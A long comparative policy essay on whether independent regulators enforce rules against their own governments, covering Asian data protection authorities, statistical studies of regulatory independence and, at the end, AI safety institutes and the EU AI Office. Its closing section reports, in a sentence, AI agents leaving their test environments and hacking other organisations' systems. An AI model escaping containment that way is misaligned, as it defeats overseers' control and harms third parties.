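The commission treated the Digital Agency much as it treated a company. On the day it gave the agency guidance, it also gave guidance to Fujitsu Japan, whose software had issued residents with other people's certificates. Guidance is a mild measure, but the commission had no power to fine anyone, and Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that it usually stops at guidance or advice.

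That equality may not last. In July 2026 Japan passed amendments that will, by July 2028, let the commission impose financial penalties for the first time. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) describes the changes as applying to business operators. The commission will be able to penalize a company only if, among other conditions, the company received money or something else of value for the violation. The new power is therefore poorly suited to ministries, which rarely sell data, and to accidents such as the My Number errors.

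Japan's privacy commission continues to act against public bodies. In December 2023 it gave guidance to four prefectures and a city that had linked disability records to the wrong people. In February 2026 it gave guidance to the city of Tokorozawa, where a tax official had looked up relatives' data to claim unlawful deductions, according to MLex's *Japan privacy watchdog warns municipality over data protection protocol failures* (2026).

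The Korean and Japanese cases show that a regulator under the head of government can act against state bodies. Legal protection within the executive seems to give a commission enough freedom to correct ministries' mistakes, but it is less clear whether that protection would let it stop a programme the government wants. Japan's government was already checking the My Number links and had good reason to want the errors fixed, so the commission's action did not conflict with the government's aims.

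### Authorities that answer to a president

Indonesia's 2022 data protection law applies to public bodies as well as companies. The law leaves it to the President to create the supervisory agency, which will answer to the President. Organisations had until October 2024 to prepare, but the agency still did not exist at the end of 2025. The communications ministry handled data protection in the meantime.

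A cyberattack in June 2024 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Attackers locked the data in a temporary national data centre and disrupted the services of more than 200 public bodies. The communications ministry, which was responsible for the centre, was both the supervisor and the body most likely to be at fault, and no separate authority could investigate it.

Sri Lanka passed its law in the same year. The law created an authority, whose board the President appoints, and the provisions establishing it took effect in 2023. But the government postponed the main duties for organisations, which were due to apply from March 2025, and parliament amended the law that October. At that point the authority had no rules to enforce, and Indonesia had not yet set up an authority to enforce its rules. Neither country yet offers much evidence of how a regulator behaves under a president. The African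 record on this question is longer.

### The Philippine election commission's chair

The President of the Philippines appoints the three members of the National Privacy Commission to three-year terms, which can be renewed once. The commission is attached to the government's information technology department, though it is legally designated as independent.

In March 2016 hackers broke into the website of the Philippine election commission, COMELEC, and copied the records of tens of millions of voters. That December the country's privacy commission found that COMELEC had violated the data protection law. It recommended criminally prosecuting COMELEC's chair, Andres Bautista, for negligence, a step few regulators have taken against the head of a national institution.

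Whether the privacy commission's recommendation was a decision against the powerful depends on Bautista's position at the time. President Benigno Aquino had appointed him in 2015, but by the time of the recommendation Rodrigo Duterte, who became President in June 2016, was in office. The House of Representatives, where Duterte's supporters had a large majority, voted to impeach Bautista in October 2017. He was not an ally of the government, so a privacy commissioner hoping to please it had no reason to protect him.

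COMELEC was not under the President either, because the constitution makes it independent. If the commission had recommended prosecuting a serving minister for the same negligence, it would have confronted the executive directly.

The case does not show that the commission was doing Duterte a favour. The breach was serious enough to explain a severe response. The commission's head, Raymund Liboro, was also an Aquino appointee, and he ruled against a fellow appointee within a year of taking office, which suggests some independence from personal loyalties. But the recommendation left the next step to prosecutors, who belong to the executive, so the case could have ended there if the target had been a friend of the President.

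### India's board and its power to exempt

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates a Data Protection Board that can fine organisations up to 2.5 billion rupees. The act describes the board as independent, but the central government appoints its members for terms of only two years and can reappoint them. Under rules that the information technology ministry issued in November 2025, a committee of three senior civil servants and two experts chosen by the government proposes candidates for chair.

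The government can dismiss members only on listed grounds and after a hearing, which gives them some protection. But their terms are so short that a minister can usually wait for a member's term to end and refuse to reappoint them.

The larger problem is that the government can exempt any state agency it names from the act's rules on personal data, on grounds such as national security, foreign relations or public order. The EU approach is narrower because each use of data needs its own justification. In India, the exemption could cover an agency's payroll as well as its surveillance files, and the board could not order the agency to do anything.

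The government must publish the names of the agencies it exempts, so courts and voters can see which bodies are outside the law, though not what those bodies do with the data.

Journalists and transparency campaigners have challenged the act in India's Supreme Court. They object to the exemption, the government's control over the board, and a provision that narrows the public's right to obtain official documents. In 2017 the court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that any state interference with it must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. An exemption for a whole agency is hard to justify as proportionate, because it is not limited to data that must be kept secret.

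The board has no enforcement record that could ease these concerns. The 2025 rules gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to comply with most of their duties.

### Thailand fines a state agency

In Thailand, where the regulator's law is in force, the digital economy ministry oversees the regulator's office. The ministry's top civil servant is vice-chair of the committee that runs it, and several other senior officials are members. These ties would be far too close by the standards the CJEU applied to Austria.

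In August 2025 the regulator nevertheless announced a fine on a state agency, one of eight fines in five cases. Attackers had broken into the agency's web application and stolen data on more than 200,000 people, some of which appeared for sale. The agency had used weak passwords, had not assessed the risks and had no data protection agreement with the company that built the system. The regulator fined the agency and the company 153,120 baht (under $5,000) each.

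The eight fines totaled about 14.5 million baht, of which the agency paid around 1 percent. A technology retailer paid 7 million baht. The violations differed, and the regulator fined the contractor the same amount as the agency, which suggests that it did not give the agency a discount. But a fine this small works mainly through embarrassment, and the regulator removed most of that by not naming the agency.

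As in South Korea, the state's offence was poor security. Thai law exempts public bodies that protect national security or public safety from most of its rules, so the regulator could hardly have brought a similar case against the intelligence services.

### Singapore and Malaysia leave out the state

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 does not apply to public agencies, a much broader exemption than the protection from fines that some European countries give their public bodies. The regulator, part of a statutory body under the digital ministry, cannot investigate a ministry, fine it or give it an order under the act.

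Two health data leaks that came to a head in January 2019 show the limits of the regulator's authority. In the first, attackers in 2018 stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics, and records of the medicines given to about 160,000 of them, including the Prime Minister. In January 2019 the regulator fined SingHealth S$250,000 and its technology provider, IHiS, S$750,000. Together these were the largest penalties it had imposed up to then.

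The health ministry's holding company owned both SingHealth and IHiS. They were state actors in practice, but the act applied to them because they were companies.

Later that month, the health ministry disclosed that the names and contact details of 14,200 people with HIV, taken from its own registry, had appeared online. HIV status is among the most harmful facts a leak can reveal, but the regulator could not act against the ministry. Police and prosecutors pursued the individuals responsible.

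The SingHealth fines therefore show that a regulator under a ministry can punish state-owned organisations, in a case that affected the Prime Minister personally. They cannot show how it would treat the ministry itself, which is outside the regulator's jurisdiction, as SingHealth would have been if it had a different legal form.

Singapore's government argues that public agencies work as a single organisation and need to share data more freely than companies do. Agencies follow separate rules, and since 2018 officials who misuse data have faced criminal penalties. These rules may be as strict as those for companies, but the government supervises its own compliance. A public inquiry examined the failures behind the SingHealth cyberattack in detail, but it was the government that decided to hold it.

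Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 covers only commercial transactions and does not apply to the federal or state governments. A minister appoints the commissioner and can issue general directions. Amendments in 2024 raised the fines and required organisations to report data breaches, but kept the government exemption.

Making the regulator in Singapore or Malaysia independent would not help citizens who complain about a ministry unless that country first extended its law to cover ministries.

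### Regulators inside the security and party apparatus

In Vietnam, the police supervise data protection. A Ministry of Public Security cybersecurity department enforced the first general rules, a 2023 decree. The ministry kept the leading role under the data protection law that took effect in January 2026, which allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual revenue for unlawful transfers of data abroad.

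The same ministry runs the national population database and the electronic identity system, so the supervisor and the holder of the data report to the same minister. The department may still discipline a local official who sells records, since the ministry has its own reasons to stop such sales, but the department has little reason to question what the ministry collects.

China's main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating cybersecurity and data laws. It also fined two of Didi's top executives 1 million yuan each.

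The fine against Didi was hardly an act of independence. Didi had listed its shares in New York in 2021 despite the regulator's concerns about data security, and the investigation began days later. The regulator accused Didi of illegally collecting facial data and photo information from users' phones, and those violations may have been real. But punishing Didi also showed other companies what might happen if they ignored the authorities' wishes.

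About three weeks before the Didi fine, an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be a Shanghai police database, said to cover a billion people. Journalists confirmed some of the entries by calling people listed in a sample. The authorities did not publicly acknowledge the leak, and no penalty for the police became known.

China's data protection law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies. If one breaks the rules, a higher state body or the regulator can order a correction, and the officials responsible can face discipline, but the large fines are for companies. Officials may have been punished in private, which outsiders cannot check. The Chinese regulator's largest fine is far bigger than that of South Korea's regulator, but only the Korean commission has publicly fined its country's interior ministry.

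## Whether formal independence predicts enforcement across many regulators

A few national cases can support almost any view of how independence affects enforcement, because countries also differ in their courts, laws and leaders. Statistical studies compare many regulators at once and can account for some of these differences.

Studies across many regulators support only part of the case for independence. In Western Europe, regulators with stronger legal protection seem somewhat freer from politics in practice. In the United States, environmental regulators fine public bodies less often than comparable private ones. But these findings come from separate studies, and neither tests whether independent regulators are stricter with the state.

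### How long regulators keep their jobs

Political influence is hard to observe directly, so *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) examines how long heads of regulators stayed in office. It covers 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. The agencies dealt with competition, financial markets, energy, telecommunications, medicines, food safety and the environment, but not data protection.

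Their score for actual independence combines two measures:

- Vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the agency's head also changed within six months. Every election counts as a change of government, even if the same party wins.
- Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that a head stays.

They standardised both measures, which means expressing each as a distance from the average in standard deviations, and combined them:

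actual independence = 1 − (standardised vulnerability + standardised turnover) ÷ 2

Suppose an agency has seen five changes of government, lost its head soon after one of them, and has heads who serve four years on average. Its vulnerability is 0.20 and its turnover is 0.25, against sample averages of 0.09 and 0.19, so it scores about 0.4. An agency whose heads serve eight years on average and never leave soon after a change of government scores about 1.6. The agencies in the sample scored between −2.03 and 1.88, with an average of 1.

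Hanretty and Koop then tested whether agencies with more legal protection scored higher on actual independence. They controlled for the rule of law, the country's size and wealth, and the number of "veto players", the parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to act. A one-standard-deviation increase in formal independence was associated with an increase of about 0.2 points in actual independence. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with an increase of about half a point.

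Better statutes alone should therefore increase actual independence only modestly. To match the actual independence of Germany's BaFin, the Greek financial regulator would need one of the strongest statutes in the sample, and Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway. However, a parliament can amend a statute much more easily than it can change a country's respect for the law.

Even this modest effect is fragile. The correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03) before Hanretty and Koop controlled for other factors, so the result depends on whether they chose the right ones. The effect also weakened, and lost statistical significance at the usual thresholds, when they counted changes of agency head within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six.

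A larger problem with measuring independence by turnover is that a head may keep the job by being obedient rather than independent. Hungary's data protection authority would score very well because Attila Péterfalvi has led it since 2012. Poland's authority would lose points because its president was replaced a month after a change of government, although it then began to penalise the misuse of voter data.

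Hanretty and Koop respond that only 26 heads served for 12 years or more, and that 18 of them worked at agencies with zero vulnerability, so those 18 were probably not subservient. This argument is partly circular, because an agency would also have zero vulnerability if its head obeyed and satisfied every new government. The biographies Hanretty and Koop cite are better evidence. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, led Sweden's environmental agency and successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river.

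In their examples, governments rarely dismissed the head of a regulator outright. In most of the political departures, the government did not reappoint the head.

### What a score for legal protection leaves out

Researchers usually measure formal independence by giving a statute points for each protection it contains. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used survey answers from 175 agencies around the world to check whether the usual items measure the same thing.

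Hanretty and Koop measured formal independence with a method borrowed from educational testing. An exam question is informative if students who do well on the rest of the exam tend to get it right. Similarly, a legal protection is a good sign of formal independence if agencies with many other protections tend to have it. A long fixed term for board members met this standard. The method of appointment did not, because agencies whose heads were appointed with less executive involvement were no better protected in other ways. Hanretty and Koop therefore dropped appointments from their scale.

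Hanretty and Koop suggest that appointments may still affect actual independence. The test shows which protections occur together, but it doesn't measure which ones change decisions. A government could give a party loyalist a secure nine-year term, and the statute would still score well on their scale.

The scale that Hanretty and Koop used for their study of chief executives gives control of the budget a weight of 0.16, compared with 1.52 for a ban on the head holding other public offices. A regulator could therefore score highly even if the finance ministry can withhold its funds. A weak link between this score and enforcement would not prove that control of the budget is harmless.

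The revised scale also matched actual independence only loosely. Hanretty and Koop found a correlation of 0.34 across 16 Western European agencies that the political scientist Martino Maggetti had assessed in detail. This would explain about 12 percent of the variation, and with so few agencies the correlation could be due to chance.

A later study, *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2018), examined what regulators decide and found that formal independence improved the quality of their work. More staff, wider powers and a more capable civil service also improved it. Formal accountability to politicians did not, which somewhat weakens the argument that independent regulators become careless without political oversight.

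But a good regulator is not always strict. It drops a weak case against a ministry, as South Africa's regulator might have done in the dispute over examination results.

### US officials on who influences their agencies

Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, asked people inside government how much political influence they saw. Their surveys of 2014 and 2020 reached 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. They compared agencies inside the executive with independent commissions, which usually have several members, fixed terms, limits on how many members may come from one party, or removal protection. Respondents rated each group's influence over their agency's policy from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal):

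| Source of influence | Executive agencies, 2014 | Independent agencies, 2014 | Executive agencies, 2020 | Independent agencies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2.93 | 1.82 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
| Congressional committees | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.66 |
| Political appointees | About 3.1 | 3.12 | About 3.1 | 3.14 |

Devins and Lewis conclude that the usual design features do not shield agencies from presidents. They argue that a president controls a commission indirectly, by naming its chair and filling vacancies with allies, or by leaving it without enough members to act. The 2020 survey also measured how much each agency's agenda had changed after the election. The major independent commissions reported about as much change as executive agencies, while smaller commissions reported much less.

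The survey's figures suggest a less sweeping conclusion. The White House had markedly less direct influence over independent agencies than over other agencies, with a gap of more than a full point in 2014. Appointees' influence also differs from the president's. The survey would count Rebecca Slaughter's influence at the FTC as that of a political appointee, although she disagreed with the President who later fired her. Appointees of an earlier president can resist the current one if their terms are secure.

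The surveys have other limits. Only 24 percent of invited officials took part in 2014, and 11 percent in 2020. Officials may also misjudge who influences a decision. The 42 independent bodies include the passenger railway Amtrak and the Postal Service, neither of which is mainly a regulator. Most importantly, the question was about policy in general, not about whether the agency would open a case against a ministry or a president's friend.

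Both surveys took place before the Supreme Court ended removal protection for commissions like the FTC in June 2026, so they could serve as a baseline. In 2020, officials at the major independent commissions rated White House influence at 1.92. A much higher rating in a new survey would suggest that removal protection had limited that influence more than Devins and Lewis believed, although the current president's style could also explain part of the rise.

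### Public bodies break more rules and pay fewer fines

The next question is how regulators treat the state. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private organisations that do the same work under the same US environmental laws. Their theory has two parts:

1. Public bodies gain less from obeying. A private water company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges. A public body also has less to fear from a violation, because it seldom faces competitors and may have political allies.
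2. Regulators gain less from punishing public bodies. A fine costs the public money, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies are also more likely to win an appeal to the courts or the legislature.

To test this, they used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They accounted for factors such as size, earlier violations, local poverty and the state in which each facility was located. Public bodies did worse on all four measures of compliance, and regulators were more lenient with them on at least one of three measures of punishment:

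| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the air rules in a given year | About 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of the air rules | About 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Failures by water utilities to test or report properly | 29 percent more | Yes |
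| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in formal action on water is also evidence of leniency, because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. But chance affects which violators a regulator punishes in a given year, so only the gap in fines is solid evidence. The compliance gap is also less certain outside the industries they chose. When they included all kinds of facilities in the air data, public bodies still appeared to comply less, but the difference was no longer significant.

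Konisky and Teodoro documented an advantage for public bodies that regulators' independence is supposed to remove, but they did not measure how independent the regulators were, so their study cannot show that independence removes it. The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces both laws together with state agencies, is part of the executive. They also compared facilities within the same state, which removed lasting differences between state regulators from the analysis. They could have tested the effect of independence by checking whether public bodies had a smaller advantage in states with more independent regulators.

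The public power plants and water utilities also differ from ministries because most belonged to local governments, which have little power over a federal or state regulator. A data protection authority may have to punish the ministry that approves its budget, so it could be more reluctant to act.

Independence would remove only some of the causes of weak enforcement against public bodies in Konisky and Teodoro's theory. A regulator whom nobody can dismiss need not fear a minister's retaliation, but it may still be lenient with public bodies to protect their services, as the UK's data protection regulator is. Its officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants, and legislators can still change the law to protect a public body. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, obtained an exemption through legislation after losing in court over its Tellico Dam. Europol did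 much the same after its supervisor ordered it to delete data.

### Companies with ties to the state

Telecommunications offers a more direct test of whether independence reduces favouritism. When EU countries opened their telephone markets, new companies had to pay the former monopolist to connect calls to its network, and a regulator oversaw the price. A high price helped the former monopolist and hurt its rivals. Many governments still owned shares in the former monopolist, so they profited if the regulator favoured it.

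Connection prices were higher where the state owned more of the former monopolist, but this effect was smaller where the regulator had more protection from the government. This is close to what defenders of independence predict, since regulators favoured a company with ties to the state and better-protected regulators did so less.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about enforcement. First, a regulator has to set some price, but it can choose never to open an investigation or punish a violation. Second, Hanretty and Koop object that the index of independence used in this field gives regulators points for their power to intervene in disputes over connections. A regulator with wide powers might lower prices even if it were not independent, so the index combines two possible causes of lower prices.

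A government can protect former state companies without changing the law. Abel Mateus, who chaired Portugal's competition authority, took aggressive action against former state-owned utilities and clashed with ministers over it. The government then declined to reappoint him, as Hanretty and Koop recount.

In one British case, political pressure may have pushed towards more enforcement. Ministers replaced the head of the Office of Fair Trading, and some observers thought they did so because he refused to open politically motivated inquiries into industries where he saw no evidence of wrongdoing. Counting every additional investigation as a sign of independence would be misleading in this case.

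Share ownership is also the easiest tie to measure. A private firm may have other ties, such as donations to the governing party or a contract to run a ministry's database. To study leniency towards such firms, researchers would need to match donations and contracts with the penalties each firm received, then compare those penalties with the ones unconnected firms received for similar violations. Neither the telecommunications result nor Konisky and Teodoro's study is based on this kind of analysis.

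### Comparisons of data protection authorities

Schütz observed in 2022 that research on data protection authorities has mostly described their laws and powers and seldom explains their behaviour. One exception is *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, in which Sivan-Sevilla compared 18 European authorities through a survey, 16 interviews and other records. He rated how widely each authority monitored organisations and how forcefully it punished them. Almost half scored medium to high on both.

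Sivan-Sevilla then looked for combinations of conditions that went with a strict approach. He considered an authority's resources and expertise, the source of its budget, and how much public attention data protection received. Two of his results concern the distance between what authorities intend and what they do:

- Some authorities with too little money and expertise still chose to monitor widely, but their actions did not match this strategy.
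- Some authorities with a soft strategy nevertheless carried out many investigations and imposed many fines where there was a link between the fines they collected and their budget.

The second result supports the worry, which also arises in Kenya and Nigeria, that income from fines distorts an authority's priorities.

Sivan-Sevilla did not include legal independence among his conditions or compare penalties for public bodies and companies. Including legal independence might not have helped much, because the GDPR gives all EU authorities nearly the same protection, which therefore cannot explain large differences in enforcement. Legal protection varies much more in Africa, but several authorities there publish too little about their cases for a fair comparison.

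Fine totals are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Sivan-Sevilla notes that earlier researchers used them to rank Germany, the UK, France and Italy as the most active enforcers, but he objects that the number and kind of violations may differ between countries. A ranking by fines also leaves out most cases, since the campaign group noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that on average only 1.3 percent of cases before EU authorities end in a fine.

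None of these studies isolates how an authority's independence affects its treatment of public bodies. The claim that independence makes data protection authorities tougher on the state rests on legal reasoning, individual cases and evidence about other regulators.

### Why more penalties can mean less enforcement

Even a researcher with complete records would need a better measure than the number of penalties. Suppose two authorities have the same legal powers over public bodies and companies, and their records for one year are as follows:

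| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violations by state actors | 40 | 10 |
| State violators penalised | 10 | 5 |
| Penalty rate for the state | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Confirmed violations by private actors | 200 | 200 |
| Private violators penalised | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty rate for private actors | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Relative rate (state ÷ private) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

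An authority can penalise more public bodies than another authority does and still favour them over companies. For example, authority A might penalise twice as many public bodies as authority B, but penalise only half as large a share of the public bodies it catches as of the companies it catches, while B penalises both at the same rate. Dividing the penalty rate for public bodies by the rate for companies reveals this difference. This relative rate also accounts for general strictness, since an authority that rarely penalises anyone will not look biased just because it rarely penalises ministries.

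The relative rate has a serious flaw, however, because it only includes violations that the authority has confirmed. Suppose public bodies in each country actually committed 50 violations. A found 40 of them. B found only 10, because its staff avoided opening cases that might annoy a minister. Suppose also that companies in each country committed 400 violations, of which each authority found 200. The calculation then changes:

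| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all state violations penalised | 10 of 50, or 20 percent | 5 of 50, or 10 percent |
| Share of all private violations penalised | 100 of 400, or 25 percent | 100 of 400, or 25 percent |
| Relative rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Authority B seemed perfectly fair before, but it now looks twice as biased as A. Prior compliance would produce this error, because an authority that avoids more of the difficult cases against the state may look fairer in the cases that remain.

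Nobody knows the true number of violations. Konisky and Teodoro faced this problem with drinking water violations, some of which US states had failed to report, according to a government audit. They argued that any bias probably hid violations by public bodies, so the real compliance gap might be larger than the one they measured.

A researcher could get around part of the problem by starting with violations that auditors, courts, journalists or ombudsmen discovered, rather than the authority itself. The researcher could list cases of data misuse by the state alongside similar cases at companies, then compare how often the authority investigated each kind. The list would still omit secret programmes, but the authority could not improve its measured record by failing to look for violations.

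The measure must also account for legal differences between countries. Belgium, for example, exempts ministries from fines, so the measure should count orders and bans there. Violations also differ in importance, and penalising five councils for late replies to citizens may take less courage than stopping one police database.

### What else could make independent regulators tougher

Suppose a careful study found that independent authorities do have higher relative rates. Several other differences between countries could explain this:

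- **Democracy.** Hanretty and Koop found that governments facing a higher risk of replacement by their opponents gave regulators more formal independence, perhaps because it would also constrain their successors. Such countries tend to have a strong opposition and a free press, which help to expose violations whatever the regulator's status.
- **Courts.** Fair courts make it more worthwhile to challenge a ministry, as the South African cases suggest. Respect for judges may also extend to other independent bodies, which is how Hanretty and Koop explain the large effect of the rule of law.
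- **Budget.** A rich country may give its authority both a better statute and more investigators, and the investigators may make the difference.
- **Leadership.** A bold commissioner can change an authority's record under an unchanged statute, and a timid one can waste strong protection.

Another explanation for the correlation is that some governments accept restraint more readily than others. In a hypothetical group of ten countries, five governments would tolerate penalties from any regulator and the rest would tolerate none. If only the tolerant governments grant independence, every independent regulator will penalise ministries and no dependent one will. Independence would then correlate perfectly with enforcement, even though the statutes granting it had no effect on enforcement.

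Such factors can also hide a real effect. Hanretty and Koop's two studies link having more veto players to less formal independence but more actual independence, possibly because a coalition government finds it hard to agree on punishing a regulator, so the regulator needs less legal protection. Formal independence could then increase actual independence among countries with similar numbers of veto players and still show no correlation across all countries, which may partly explain why the raw correlation was only 0.03.

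Researchers can roughly account for wealth, staffing and the quality of courts, but a government's willingness to accept restraint is much harder to measure. They can best isolate the effect of independence by studying changes that the government did not choose. The EU Court of Justice forced such a change on Austria, which replaced its data protection commission in 2014. The German reform that followed a similar judgment is less useful because it concerned the supervision of companies.

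A researcher could compare the Austrian authority's relative rate before and after 2014 and check whether it rose more than in a country that made no change. The period after the reform would cover little more than four years, because it would have to end before May 2018, when the GDPR gave every EU authority new powers. If the authority confirmed ten violations by public bodies a year, one more penalty would raise that year's penalty rate for public bodies by ten percentage points, so only a large effect could be distinguished from chance.

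## AI safety institutes: their place in government and what the evidence implies

AI safety institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The UK founded the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). No study has compared dependent and independent bodies that test AI models, and there are few independent ones to study because almost every such body belongs to a ministry or relies on one for money.

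### Seven institutes without legal powers

| Institute | Place in government | Legal basis | Who chooses its head | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Government decision | The government | The department's budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National standards institute (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Decision of the department | The department | NIST's budget, which Congress approves |
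| Japan AI Safety Institute | A technology promotion agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | The agency, whose own head the economy minister appoints | Government grants |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | A state research institute under the science ministry | A 2026 law lets the science minister run such an institute | The research institute | The science ministry |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | The university | The digital regulator and the national research fund |
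| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Government decision | The ministry | C$50 million over five years from the federal budget |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | A programme of the information technology ministry, working through universities and other partners | Government decision | The ministry | The programme's budget |

All seven institutes need a company's consent to test a model before its release. Without it, they can test only what is already public. No law guarantees their right to publish the results, and the institutes cannot order a company to fix or withdraw a model. Their heads have no protection against removal.

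South Korea comes closest to giving its institute legal backing. Its 2026 law gives the science ministry, rather than the institute, the power to investigate companies and fine them up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The law exempts AI built only for defence or national security. In Singapore, a university employs the institute's researchers, which puts some distance between them and the ministries, though the government could still stop funding their work.

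An executive that created an institute by its own decision can also redefine it without needing a vote in the legislature, as the UK and US governments did in 2025. In February, UK ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

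### The UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office

The UK institute was part of the science and technology ministry until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office therefore employs the people who look for AI's dangers and is also supposed to get civil servants to use more AI.

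The UK arrangement resembles one that the EU Court of Justice rejected in Austria, where the head of government's department employed the data protection commission's staff. The conflict of interest is milder in the UK because the institute mostly tests companies' products, while the Austrian commission had to decide whether the department that employed its staff had broken the law. The UK conflict would become more serious if, for example, the institute found that a model the government was about to buy for every ministry could be tricked into revealing confidential files.

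Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which runs the government's AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with building up the institute's research and supporting work on economic growth. Gilardi and Maggetti would count such movement between an agency and politics as a sign of low actual independence. But it also means the Prime Minister gets advice from someone who knows the institute's test results.

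The institute has shown that it can deliver alarming news. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work for more powerful systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon.

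However, the letter suited the Prime Minister's plans. He had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027, and he used the letter to introduce four principles for that work. The directors did not criticise anything the government had done. A published finding that embarrassed a minister would be a stronger sign of actual independence.

### Seventeen days without new models

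In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to new American models for reasons unrelated to British ministers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. One reason it gave was that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It also wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

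The request extended a control the US executive was already using at home. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described how the administration dictated which companies could use new models from the two developers. Anthropic had also declined to give the UK institute a model in late August or earlier in September, since *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that its September refusal was the second within a month.

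The White House dropped the request after 17 days. On 12 October the UK Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the UK's institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

Protecting the institute's directors from removal would not have helped here, because nobody threatened them. A legal right to test models before their release in the UK would have helped more, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between the White House's request and British law. They could still have delayed the British release, which would have hurt UK users more than it hurt the companies. The institute probably regained access faster because it had a government to negotiate for it, which is a reason to keep it close to government.

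### The EU AI Office

The EU has given one body most of the powers that the seven institutes lack. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the AI Office supervises their developers. Since August 2026 these powers have allowed it or the European Commission to:

- demand documents from a developer
- evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so
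- require the developer to reduce a serious risk
- restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn
- fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The AI Office is a department of the Commission, which holds the enforcement powers and decides whether to fine. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French minister cannot order the AI Office to spare a French developer. But the Commission is an executive. It proposes laws, negotiates trade with the United States and helps pay for large computing centres that European AI companies will use. If the AI Office had to meet the standard that the Court of Justice set for German data protection authorities, it would fail, because its superiors may have their own interest in a case.

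The first major cases may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, had left their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that the Commission had already asked both how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the Commission cannot go further, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product's release.

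Investigating two American companies would take the Commission some courage if Washington objected. But it would reveal little about how the Commission treats its own allies, because neither company is a European champion. A case against a European developer that several governments had funded would reveal more.

### Stricter rules where the state is the suspect

The AI Act leaves most other enforcement to national authorities. Article 70 requires them to work "independently, impartially and without bias" and requires governments to give them enough money and qualified staff. Unlike the GDPR, it sets no minimum term of office, does not limit dismissals and does not forbid instructions from a minister. A government can therefore choose an agency that answers to a ministry.

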